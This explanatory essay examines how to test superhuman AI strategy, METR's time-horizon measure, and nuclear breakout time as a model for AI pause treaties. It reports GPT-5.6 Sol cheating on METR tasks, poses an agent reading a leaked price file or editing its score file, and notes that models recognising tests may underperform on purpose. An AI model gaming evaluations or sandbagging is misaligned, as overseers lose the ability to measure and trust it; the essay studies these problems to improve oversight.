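The third version suggests that players can resort to nuclear weapons without a menu of actions. The most important test is the missing one, with a menu but no set objective, because it would show whether a menu can cause escalation by itself. A menu that lists a dozen kinds of attack may lead a player to consider attacks they otherwise wouldn't have.

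An experiment could fill all four cells with the same models and the same crisis, but each cell would need several games. Suppose researchers run two versions three times each, and all three games of one version go nuclear while none of the other's do. If the version made no difference, there would still be a 10% chance that the three nuclear games all came from the same version. With five games each, the chance of such a split is below 1%. Detecting smaller differences would take far more games. When every player is a language model, extra games cost little, so there is little reason to run only three.

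### Testing the quality of a plan

Even a complete version of that experiment would explain only behaviour. Testing the quality of a plan also requires agreement on what the plan is for. Lamparth and colleagues gave their players three priorities in order: protect American service members, limit damage to the carrier group, and avoid escalating the crisis. That ranking can leave unclear which of two plans is better. Suppose plan A is expected to lead to 10 American deaths near Taiwan and carries a 1% risk of war, while plan B is expected to lead to 12 and carries a 0.1% risk. Plan A is better if the judges count only deaths in the immediate clash. But if they also count deaths in a possible war, and that war would kill 10,000 Americans, the expected deaths come to 110 for plan A and 22 for plan B. The testers have to settle such questions before they see any plans, or the judges may choose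 the goal that favours the plan they already like.

Judges should also not know who wrote a plan. An editor can rewrite all the plans in one format and deliver them at the same time, so that judges can't identify the machine's plans by their style or speed. Afterwards, each judge guesses the source of every plan. If the guesses are right about half the time, the judges couldn't tell which plans were the machine's.

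Experts may also disagree about what a good plan is, which the testers can measure. Let $p_o$ be the share of plans on which two judges agree, and $p_e$ the share on which they would agree by chance. A common measure of agreement, Cohen's kappa, is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Suppose two officers each pass 80 of 100 plans. If they marked at random at that rate, they would agree on about 68. If they actually agree on 84, kappa is 0.5, meaning their agreement is halfway between chance and perfect. The 84% figure alone makes their judgement look more dependable than it is. When agreement is this modest, a small lead for the AI could come from the choice of judges, and a larger panel would reduce that risk.

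Judges can agree and still be wrong, so the plans also need to be tested against opponents. The AI and the best available human staffs could each command the same side in the same crisis, with the same information, against the same group of experienced officers. Those officers should play repeatedly and study earlier games, because a new planner may win at first only because its opponents don't know how it plays. If the AI wins 14 of its first 20 games and 7 of its last 20, while the human staffs win 10 in both periods, the opponents have probably learned to beat the AI.

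Repeated games also reveal rare disasters that an average can hide. A planner that gains a slightly better settlement in 99 crises but starts a nuclear war in the hundredth is a bad strategist. If a planner plays $n$ independent games without a disaster, the 95% upper limit on its true disaster rate is roughly $3/n$. Thirty games without a disaster are therefore consistent with a true rate of one in ten, and ruling out a rate of 1% takes about 300 such games.

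Nobody is likely to assemble senior officers for 300 long wargames. League and Dawson think even a well-funded programme couldn't run enough games with human players to control for everything that matters, including the players' backgrounds and mood on the day. AI opponents are much cheaper, but an AI planner could beat a thousand of them by exploiting habits that people don't have. A sensible compromise would be to use AI opponents to search for weaknesses and rare disasters, then have human experts play a smaller number of blind games against the version that passes those tests.

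## Can the length of tasks an AI completes mark the threshold?

Wargames against human experts are expensive partly because the experts have to come back for every new system. METR, which tests AI abilities, mostly needs them only once. It pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, records how long they take, and then gives the same tasks to each new model. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Because the horizon is measured in hours of work rather than points on a test, a long enough one looks like a natural threshold.

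### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that no benchmark was both easy enough for the models of 2019 and hard enough for those of 2025. METR therefore combined three sets of tasks and measured the difficulty of each task by how long it takes a person. These times range from a second to many hours. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity.

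METR times professionals who have about five years' relevant experience on average, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI, and METR asks them to work fast. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person finishes in 2 hours and another in 8, the result is $\sqrt{2 \times 8} = 4$ hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks.

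Next, METR puts the model in a harness, adjusts the harness on a small separate set of tasks, and runs the model six times on each task in the test. Software scores the runs, and people review any that look like cheating. METR then fits a curve to the successes and failures. Let $t$ be the human time for a task, $h$ the model's 50% horizon, and $b$ a number for how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The predicted chance of success is

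$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^b}$$

This is a logistic curve in the logarithm of $t$, so doubling the length of a task has the same effect on the odds of success whether it starts at one minute or ten hours. When $t = h$, the formula gives 50%. Setting $p$ to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon:

$$h_{80} = h \times 4^{-1/b}$$

A 50% horizon describes a model's average success across tasks of that length, and its chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, a range close to GPT-5's horizon, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, and AI agents usually finish them several times faster.

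If task length is to mark the threshold, the most important choice is whose completion times to use. METR compares its contractors with a new hire or a freelancer, because they are skilled but don't know the project. A model with a 16-hour horizon completes half the tasks that take such a person two working days. Its horizon would still be 16 hours even if the best expert in the field could finish those tasks in five hours and almost never fail.

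### Claude Mythos Preview and an 80-hour task

METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026. Take its 50% horizon as 16 hours and its 80% horizon as 3 hours 6 minutes, or 3.1 hours. The first is 5.16 times the second, so $b$ is $\ln 4/\ln 5.16$, or about 0.845. The predicted chance of success on an 80-hour task, which is two weeks' work for a person, is then

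$$p(80) = \frac{1}{1 + (80/16)^{0.845}} \approx 0.20$$

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam puts the 80% horizon at 4 hours instead. This makes $b$ equal to 1 and the chance of success at 80 hours about 17%.

The two answers are close because they assume the same kind of curve. If the model instead had a constant risk of making a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of work, its success rate would halve with every extra 16 hours, leaving about 3% at 80 hours. This curve fits the 80% horizon less well, putting it at 5.2 hours. But that is little reason to trust the first curve at 80 hours, because METR calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with this set of tasks, and the 20% figure is extrapolated from a starting point already at that limit.

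The human times are also least reliable for the longest tasks. When METR (2026) released this set, called Time Horizon 1.1, in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, by the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), notes that METR estimated a 50% horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so few remained that could show the limit of its ability. If a government had promised to act at a horizon of 40 hours, this result could not have shown whether the model had reached it.

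### One model with three horizons

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exposed a different problem in June 2026. METR (2026) detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR normally counts a run as a failure if the model breaks the rules or exploits a loophole. Sol's horizon depended almost entirely on that choice, as the figures from R&D World show:

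| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours (confidence interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

Excluding the attempts also removed the data for several of the longest tasks, so the middle estimate is very uncertain. METR does not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

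Deciding what counts as cheating would be even harder in a test of strategy, because good strategists often find ways around the rules. Suppose an agent is negotiating to buy a company and finds the seller's lowest acceptable price in a file left unprotected by mistake. A board looking for a trustworthy negotiator should count that as a failure, but someone testing whether the agent could outmanoeuvre people who want to stop it should count it as a success, since the same trick could work outside the test. If the agent instead edits the file that holds its score, it gains nothing it could use in a real negotiation.

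### The longer and messier tasks of November 2026

METR updated the measure on 20 November 2026 to include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". Relying on a report in The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. If that continued, task length would grow from a 40-hour week to a 2,000-hour working year in about 20 months.

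The models did worse on the open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, which used five tasks to judge how much the model might speed up AI research, had already included a set of rated arguments (METR, 2026). Deciding what is worth testing, or which of two arguments is better, is much closer to strategy than fixing a program is. A model could therefore pass a threshold of one working week while its judgement was still worse than people's.

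Records of real work also suggest shorter horizons than the benchmark does. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on research tasks needing two to four hours of human work, and from 13% to 35% on tasks needing four to eight hours. These figures would put the agents' 50% horizon in OpenAI's research at around two hours. Success rates also varied by type of task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some of the code that runs finished models.

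Naam puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes for OpenAI's research tasks, after adjusting for unclear instructions and faulty tools, and at 9 minutes for Google's. He concludes that charts like METR's are badly misleading about real work. The choice of people to time explains some, but not all, of the gap between his figures and METR's. An employee who knows the project can be up to ten times as fast as the newcomers METR times, so a ten-hour task on METR's scale might be a one-hour task on OpenAI's. Other evidence also indicates that messy work is harder. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026), of the research group Epoch AI, tested six models on the group's own tasks, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee.

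A time horizon applies only to the kind of task used to measure it. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to fields such as self-driving and general computer use, with less reliable data. Horizons grew similarly fast in these fields but differed in length, and METR expects them to span several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. Even a very long horizon in software is therefore weak evidence of a long one in negotiation or military planning.

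### Equal time and equal money

METR uses people only to time the tasks, so a horizon doesn't show whether people or AI would score higher given the same amount of time. METR's RE-Bench (2024) made that comparison on seven AI research problems. With a total of two hours per problem, the best AI agents scored four times as high as the human experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the best agent, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high.

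Those agents are long out of date. In Jaffe and Sherburn's newer comparison, which also gave both sides equal time, Opus 5.5 matched the best human attempts. On that kind of task, people no longer seem to gain a clear lead when given several days. But testing strategy with a single deadline can still mislead, as it would have in RE-Bench, where the result at two hours was the opposite of the result at 32.

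RE-Bench also allowed several attempts within the total time and counted the best one. This suits research, where a failed experiment wastes little more than time. In strategy, a first attempt often can't be discarded. A manufacturer, for example, can't negotiate with its only supplier 16 times and keep the best contract. A system that does well by making many quick attempts would therefore lose much of its advantage in strategy.

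People and AI can also be compared at equal budgets. METR's "expenditure horizon", described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, is the budget at which people and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. The AI gives better value below that budget, and people do above it. METR tested this measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated that people need about $2,500 of work for each 1% increase in speed. Six models were each given up to $10,000 per run, and their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, made training about 1% and 1.5% faster.

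The human cost is very uncertain, and newer models may do better. But the method has an advantage for strategy because it measures how much a plan improves the outcome, rather than whether the plan passes. A company could ask how much it would have to spend on an AI adviser to get plans that earn as much as those of a $1 million consulting team. It wouldn't need to decide how many hours of thought a good plan takes.

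### Why working hours are a poor measure of strategy

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's list of ways in which its original tasks differ from real ones. Software can score every task, and no task involves other agents. Few tasks require careful use of a limited resource, and mistakes have serious consequences in very few. Rivals, limited resources and serious consequences for mistakes are much of what makes strategy hard, so a model could have a very long time horizon on these tasks without showing that it can handle them.

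Even with better tasks, working time would still be a problematic scale. Marcus argues in *The latest AI scaling graph* that human time was a flawed measure of difficulty even for software. The objection is stronger for strategy, because a decision can take less time than routine bookkeeping and still be extremely hard to get right. Netflix's founders say that they offered to sell the company to the video-rental chain Blockbuster for $50 million in 2000, and that Blockbuster declined after one meeting. Blockbuster went bankrupt ten years later.

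The working time and the delay before the consequences appeared differed by a factor of tens of thousands. METR's scale measures only working time, whereas breakout time in nuclear arms control is the calendar time until a result. A system could reach a one-month horizon by writing software that would take a person a month of work, without ever having to predict how anyone will react, so that horizon doesn't show that it can plan a month ahead. The plans in the Air Force's DASH-3 experiment took people about 19 minutes each, so even a perfect planner would get a short horizon if it were measured on tasks like those.

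Success in strategy is also seldom pass or fail. Nobody can say for certain that Blockbuster was wrong not to buy Netflix, because it might have bought the company and ruined it. Even when results are easier to measure, someone has to choose a pass mark, and that choice can determine the horizon. Suppose an AI conducts many 20-hour negotiations, and its scores are normally distributed with a mean of 60 points and a standard deviation of 10. With a pass mark of 50, it succeeds 84% of the time, so 20 hours is within its 80% horizon. Raising the pass mark to 70 lowers its success rate to 16%, which puts 20 hours far beyond even its 50% horizon.

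Chess shows that a long time horizon and superhuman ability are different things. The chess engine Stockfish beats every human but can't complete even the shortest programming task, so it has no time horizon on METR's tasks. If the tasks were instead chess positions that take grandmasters between a minute and an hour to solve, Stockfish would solve nearly all of them. Its success rate would never fall to 50%, the level that defines the horizon, and adding harder positions might not change that.

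### What a task set for strategy would need

A time horizon for strategy would have to be measured on tasks with opponents who react, limited resources, and mistakes the player can't undo. Each task would also have to be one continuous piece of work. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, and the same should apply to a thousand separate price negotiations. A campaign to enter a new market would qualify, because the first month's prices affect what rivals do in the sixth month.

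The pass mark should be the performance of the best human experts. Testers could give the best available human team and the AI the same amount of time, have each play against the same opponents, and count a success whenever the AI gets the better result. The 50% horizon would then be the task length at which the two are equally good. If the AI won 70% of two-hour crises, 50% of 40-hour campaigns and 35% of 200-hour campaigns, a company would know which decisions to give it. But if a later version won 60% at every length, there would be no 50% horizon to report, even though the evidence for superhuman strategy would be much stronger. Testers should therefore publish the win rate at each length and treat the horizon as a summary.

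For this measure to work, longer tasks also have to be harder, which the testers would need to check. The smaller the slope $b$, the more a scoring error changes the measured horizon. If a flaw in the scoring raised a model's success rate from 50% to 55%, its measured horizon would grow by about 27% with the slope from the Mythos example. With a slope of 0.1, meaning longer tasks are barely harder, the same flaw would make the horizon more than seven times as long.

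To find out whether the delay matters more than the work, testers could record both for every task. With $t$ for working time and $d$ for the delay before the consequences appear, they would fit

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a - b\ln t - c\ln d$$

where $a$ sets the overall success rate and $c$ is the effect of delay. If $c$ turned out large and $b$ close to zero, a horizon in working hours would be measuring the wrong thing. The tasks would have to include quick decisions with distant consequences as well as long projects with immediate ones, because otherwise the two effects couldn't be separated. A simulator can compress the years of delay, but then the result depends on how well it predicts what real rivals and customers would do.

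The human results would be expensive to collect, though testers could reuse them. If three teams of five people worked on a task for 80 hours per person, they would put in 1,200 hours of expert work. At the $119 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn paid, 30 such tasks would cost about $4.3 million, not including pay for the opponents.

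## Can breakout time from nuclear arms control be applied to AI?

A task set like that would take years to build, and a government worried about a dangerous AI system may have to set a limit sooner. In nuclear arms control, proof that a country has a bomb comes too late to be useful, so analysts estimate the country's breakout time, which is how long it would need to make the material for a bomb. Several people have proposed doing something similar for AI, with a limit set some distance short of the dangerous ability.

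### Counting kilograms and days

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that countries don't divert civilian material into weapons. Its glossary (IAEA, 2022) defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive can't be ruled out. "Conversion time" is how long it takes to turn the material into the metal parts of a weapon. "Detection time" is the longest a diversion may go unnoticed, and the agency sets goals for it based on how quickly someone could use the material.

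| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg of plutonium | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

Uranium-235 is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. It makes up about 0.7% of natural uranium, at least 20% of highly enriched uranium and around 90% of the uranium in a typical weapon.

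Breakout time is the significant quantity divided by the rate of production. If a plant can produce 305 kg of uranium-235 a year at weapons grade, it makes about twelve significant quantities a year, and the first takes

$$T_{\text{breakout}} = \frac{25}{305}\ \text{years} \approx 30\ \text{days}$$

Whether 30 days is long enough depends on how fast other countries can notice and act. The rule is

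$$T_{\text{breakout}} > T_{\text{detection}} + T_{\text{response}}$$

If inspectors need up to a month to notice a breakout, the plant in the example leaves no time to respond. Cutting its output to a twelfth would raise breakout time to about a year, leaving about eleven months to respond. Some of that time would be spent deciding what a finding means. Gan points out that an American assessment of START, the treaty limiting US and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, treated collecting information, judging how much a violation matters and having countermeasures ready as separate tasks.

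### The one-year target in the Iran deal

In 2015 Iran and six world powers agreed to limits on Iran's nuclear programme. American negotiators wanted a breakout time of at least a year, up from two or three months. Limiting the number of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, wasn't enough, because a country with a stock of partly enriched uranium can break out faster. By the standard formula for enrichment work, the plant in the example would need about 8 days instead of 30 if it started with uranium enriched to 3.67%, the highest level the deal allowed. It would use about 840 kg of that uranium, but the deal let Iran keep only about 200 kg.

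The United States left the deal in May 2018, a little over two years after it took effect, and Iran later exceeded the deal's limits. In February 2023 Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress that Iran's breakout time had fallen from about a year to about 12 days, but two years later Iran still had no bomb.

Breakout time covers only the material, so this is less of a contradiction than it sounds. Engineers still have to turn the uranium into metal, build a device that compresses it and fit the device to a missile. Breakout time also doesn't measure intent, so two countries with identical plants have the same breakout time even if only one wants a bomb.

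Secret sites are a more serious problem. If a country's declared plant would take a year to produce 25 kg and a hidden plant would take six weeks, running both would produce it in under six weeks, while the official estimate would still be a year. The Iran deal therefore needed inspectors to watch uranium mines and centrifuge workshops as well as the enrichment plants, to make it harder to supply a hidden plant.

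### A cap two to three years from danger

In September 2026, before a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, an essay posted online proposed modeling a pause in AI development on the Iran deal. The pause would cap permitted AI at a level from which a skilled, well-funded team would need at least two to three years to reach gravely dangerous systems.

The argument for applying breakout time to AI is that AI models help build their successors. If better models speed up research, going from 80% to 100% of the way to a dangerous system takes less time than going from 60% to 80%. A model 80% of the way there may be harmless on its own, but a rogue developer who started from it might finish before anyone noticed. A cap based only on current capabilities would still allow that model.

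The author wants two to three years because the estimates are so uncertain, and wants to be confident of at least one actual year so that slow human institutions have time to react. The author admits that one year is somewhat arbitrary, but would much rather aim for three years and get one than aim for one and get four months. If an estimate could be three times too long, as in both examples, the target has to be three times as long as detection and response take.

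The best existing systems would already exceed this cap. The author believes AI is only one to two years from full recursive self-improvement, which would need no human help. The author's gut instinct is therefore to destroy the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of at least OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1.

Destroying weights has a limit, though, because anyone can download an open-weight model and nobody can recall all the copies. By the author's estimate, the best open models are six to eight months behind the leading closed ones. That puts the open models about 18 to 32 months from danger, so deleting every closed model might still not achieve a two-year breakout time.

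The remaining option is to restrict chips, which slows progress from any starting point. In the author's illustration, a pause that permits GPT-6 might have the same breakout time as one that permits the weaker Fable 5.0 but twice as many chips. The limits would also change over time. If somebody leaked a method that made training 20% more efficient, the authority running the pause might order developers to go back to an earlier model. If somebody released an open model above the cap, the authority would reduce the number of chips any organisation could hold.

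Using breakout time to set a limit on AI is sensible. But the proposal includes no method for calculating how far a given model is from danger, so an inspector couldn't use it to check whether the limit was low enough.

### Gan's model of a pause

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, does calculate a breakout time, though from assumed numbers. His model has two countries, a leader and a follower. AI capability, $F$, runs from 0 at Automated Coder to 1 at top-expert-dominating AI, which is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The leader's progress per month is

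$$\frac{dF}{dt} = \phi(F)\,(xK)^{1/2}$$

Here $K$ is the leader's total computing power and $x$ is the share it uses to make models more capable. Because of the square root, four times the computing power only doubles the speed of progress. $\phi(F)$ is the productivity of research, which rises tenfold as $F$ goes from 0 to 1 and AI does more of the work. Computing power doubles every six months. At full speed, the leader takes 18 months to go from $F = 0$ to $F = 1$, and the first half takes about 15 of them.

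The follower, whose capability is $F_B$, has its own research and also learns from the leader. While it is behind, its progress is

$$\frac{dF_B}{dt} = a\,e^{\gamma t}\,\frac{\phi(F_B)}{\phi(0)} + \delta\,(F - F_B)$$

The first term is its own research, which starts at speed $a$ and grows at rate $\gamma$ as it gets more chips. The second is diffusion, the spread of ideas from the leader, which closes a fixed fraction $\delta$ of the remaining gap each month.

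Suppose the leader stops. If the follower's own research ran at a constant speed, it would close a gap of $G$ in

$$T = \frac{1}{\delta}\ln\left(1 + \frac{\delta G}{a}\right)$$

For example, if the follower is 30 points behind, gains 1 point a month from its own research and closes 10% of the remaining gap each month by diffusion, it starts by gaining 4 points a month. It takes about 14 months to catch up, rather than the 7.5 it would take at that speed, because there is less to copy as the gap narrows.

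In Gan's main example the follower is six months behind when the leader reaches Automated Coder, and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. Both countries then agree to pause. The gap between them stays the same, but their chips keep multiplying, so a country that cheats later can move faster. The follower's catch-up time plays the part of breakout time:

| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up |
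|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months |
| 6 | 10.25 months |
| 12 | 8.61 months |
| 18 | 7.10 months |
| 24 | 5.74 months |

Inspectors who could detect cheating within ten months would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later, even though both countries had kept their promises and neither had better AI than before. The detection standard would therefore have to tighten as the pause went on, rather than stay fixed like the nuclear ones.

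### When cheating pays

Gan then asks how long both countries would want to stay in the agreement. He gives each outcome a value. For either country, mutual cooperation is worth 2.5, a race 1.0, and a successful secret advance 3.2. If the other side catches the cheater in time, it restarts its own programme and both end up in a race. Let $p$ be the chance of catching the cheater in time. Cheating doesn't pay if

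$$3.2\,(1-p) + 1.0\,p \le 2.5$$

which requires $p$ to be at least about 32%. If inspections produce findings at random, at an average rate of $m$ a month, the chance of at least one finding in a window of $w$ months is $1 - e^{-mw}$. To reach 32%, $mw$ has to be at least 0.383. A window half as long therefore needs twice as much monitoring.

In the example, each country pays $27m$ for monitoring. Neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing, so $m$ can't exceed 0.056, and the window must therefore be at least 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to that length 18.9 months into the pause. After that, at least one country would rather race than pay for enough monitoring.

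The 32% standard is much lower than the nuclear rule. It is enough to deter a government that weighs the outcomes as Gan assumes, but a government that cheats anyway has a 68% chance of success. Even if both countries paid the most they were willing to, they would have only about a 50% chance of catching a cheater in time at the start of the pause. Raising that to 95% would take about four and a half times as much monitoring as either would pay for. Someone who thinks a single breakout could be catastrophic should therefore not treat the agreement as safe up to month 18.9.

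Gan is clear that his inputs describe a scenario and are not estimates. He takes the 18-month period, the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which bases them on its own judgement. He also says that no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and to control over AI. Changing the inputs one at a time shows how much they matter:

| Change to the main example | Last month in which both would cooperate |
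|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |
| Both do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |

If the game uses the risks of catastrophe from the rest of the scenario instead of its own assumed risks, a race is so dangerous at first that the leader would rather let the follower win than restart. The leader's threat to respond therefore isn't believable. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, so cooperation works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

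The shrinking catch-up time is the more dependable result. It appears in every version in which the follower starts out behind, because a fixed gap takes less time to close as the stock of chips grows. Anyone designing a pause should account for this, but should not write the 18.9-month figure into a treaty.

### Hidden chips in Plan A

Gan intends his model as a test for agreements like Plan A, which the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends through a detailed story. In the story, the United States and China act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), they do this by slowing research, making laboratories more open, and spreading power across more companies and countries. The two governments reach an agreement in 2029, raise a shared limit on AI capability step by step, pause at about the level of top human experts in 2035, and restart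 in 2040.

Gan's figure of 18.9 months is not a forecast for Plan A, because the pause in his example begins when the leader reaches Automated Coder, while Plan A's pause begins at about the point where his capability scale ends. Gan's follower also cheats by running its whole normal research programme in secret, with all the chips that would go into it, which Plan A is designed to make impossible.

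In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote some of Plan A's text, describes how both governments would control the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones and move nearly all of them to data centres that the other side's auditors could inspect. The largest data centres are hard to hide because they are as big as small cities and use as much electricity as a power station produces. The governments would find most of the rest through chip companies' customer records. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a country using the missing 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself very fast.

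Gan's equation gives a roughly similar answer. Suppose a secret project has 1.5% of the computing power that the leader initially uses for research, gets no more, and learns nothing from anyone else. It starts at about an eighth of the leader's speed, since the square root of 1.5% is about 12%. Going from 0 to 1 would take it more than 20 years, compared with 18 months for the leader. The exact figure means little, but it shows why one analysis can put the danger a year away and another more than a decade away, since the answer depends mostly on how many chips the cheater can use without anyone noticing.

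A secret project would still learn from others, though, because Plan A requires developers to publish their research so that no company can hide a dangerous discovery. The plan tries to limit this by getting most progress from more chips rather than better algorithms, since a secret project can copy an algorithm but not a data centre. Plan A's team remains very unsure how a covert project would go, and its members had different intuitions.

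The response to cheating would also be different. In Gan's model, the country that discovers a breakout can only restart its own research. Under Plan A, each side would build new data centres with remote kill switches, or in third countries where its rival could destroy them without starting a major war. If that worked, a late discovery would be less disastrous because the cheater could lose most of its computing power. But its rival couldn't target the hidden chips without knowing where they were.

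### Uranium and AI progress

Most of the work of enriching uranium is in the early stages, so a country can be much closer to a bomb than its enrichment level suggests. Starting with partly enriched uranium cuts the plant's breakout time from 30 days to 8. The September essay is therefore not quite right to describe enrichment as steady, on the grounds that having half the material for a bomb doesn't help a country make the other half faster. The essay contrasts this with AI, where progress speeds up further progress. In both fields, then, a cap has to be well below the dangerous level.

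But breakout time is harder to predict for AI than for nuclear weapons. An engineer who knows the size of a uranium stock, its enrichment level and the number of centrifuges can calculate the remaining time with a formula. Uranium doesn't make centrifuges spin faster, but an AI model may speed up AI research. It may double researchers' productivity or barely help them, and the disagreements over how much AI speeds up coding show how hard it is to tell which. If a developer would reach a dangerous level of capability in 24 months at the current pace, a model that doubled the pace from the start would cut that to 12.

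Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium, seal the containers and install cameras, but there is no equally direct way to measure an AI model's abilities. Test scores depend on the harness, which is the software that runs the model and gives it tools, and a model that recognises a test may do badly on purpose. An inspector who relies on test scores could therefore believe that a developer is two years from a dangerous capability when it is six months away.

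AI models also differ from enriched uranium in that they can be copied. A country that wants 25 kg of enriched uranium in each of two places has to produce 50 kg, but someone who steals a copy of a model's weights gets the whole model. Theft can therefore eliminate most of the breakout time at once. To prevent it, Plan A would put the models in data centres with outside connections so slow that sending out the weights would take decades, and guards would search people for storage devices.

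An AI developer could also break out by accident, whereas enriching 25 kg of uranium to 90% has to be deliberate. The developer might train a model within all the agreed limits and discover afterwards that it can do far more than anyone expected. The rule about detection and response assumes that somebody decides to break out and then needs time to finish, but in this case the dangerous ability may already exist by the time the developer learns of it.

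Some parts of the AI supply chain are easier to control than the nuclear supply chain. The September essay notes that centrifuge parts usually have Western, Chinese and Russian suppliers. But only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. It sells about 60 a year, for $200 million to $400 million each. Inspectors could track 60 machines much more easily than thousands of small shipments of steel and carbon fibre, though this would not control chips that already exist.

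### The clock needs an endpoint

Breakout time is the time needed to reach a particular threshold. In nuclear arms control, the threshold is a significant quantity of material, and inspectors and the inspected country can agree on what 25 kg is. There is no agreed threshold for AI. The September essay begins with systems that could take control from humans or help individuals cause mass casualties, but it sets its target of two to three years using full recursive self-improvement or the ability to carry out biological attacks. A model might give serious help with a biological attack years before it could take control of anything, so the same cap could have several breakout times.

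Gan's model has a similar problem, because whether the follower threatens the agreement depends on how success is defined. A follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader after 12 months, and Gan counts that as a successful breakout. But if the leader restarts on schedule after 36 months, it still reaches top-expert-dominating AI first, in month 39.6. Gan acknowledges that the follower's breakout isn't decisive if success means reaching that level first.

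Regulation within one country needs an endpoint too. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes pacing as controlling when developers create AIs above "a specified capability level", so someone has to define that level.

None of these endpoints is superhuman strategy. The milestones in Gan's model measure progress through AI research, and strategic ability might arrive earlier or later than they suggest. Breakout time can only be measured to a defined endpoint, so a government that wants two years' warning of a strategically superhuman agent first has to define what such an agent can do, compared with whom and under what conditions.

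Breakout time can, however, make an imprecise definition less harmful. In Gan's scenario, the leader takes 15 months to get halfway along the scale and 3 more to reach the end. Suppose inspectors think danger begins at the end, but it begins halfway. They expect to have 18 months but have only 15. Now suppose they are right about where danger begins, but a developer they believe to be at the start is already halfway. They expect to have 18 months but have only 3. When progress accelerates this much, an error about where developers are now reduces the time available far more than an equally large error about where danger begins.

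Negotiators who disagree about the endpoint could therefore use the earliest plausible one and lose only a little time, if progress accelerates like that. They should put more effort into finding out what the most advanced developers already have, including unreleased models. They would still have to write the endpoint into the agreement itself. Even the IAEA says its glossary has no legal status and shouldn't be used to settle disputes over definitions.

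### Limits on training compute

Because abilities are hard to observe, a treaty could limit something inspectors can count. Scher and colleagues propose a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would limit the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Inspectors would track AI chips and check what their owners use them for.

This allows a calculation much like the one for uranium. If a treaty bans training runs of more than $Q$ operations, and someone has $N$ hidden chips that each perform $r$ useful operations a second, the time needed to reach the limit is

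$$T = \frac{Q}{N\,r}$$

Suppose the limit is $10^{24}$ operations and each chip performs $4 \times 10^{14}$ a second, which is realistic for an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip introduced in 2022. With 1,000 hidden chips, a cheater reaches the limit in about 29 days, almost the same time as for the uranium plant. With 16 chips, it takes about five years. Inspectors enforcing this limit would therefore have to find clusters of a few hundred chips, but could ignore someone with two or three.

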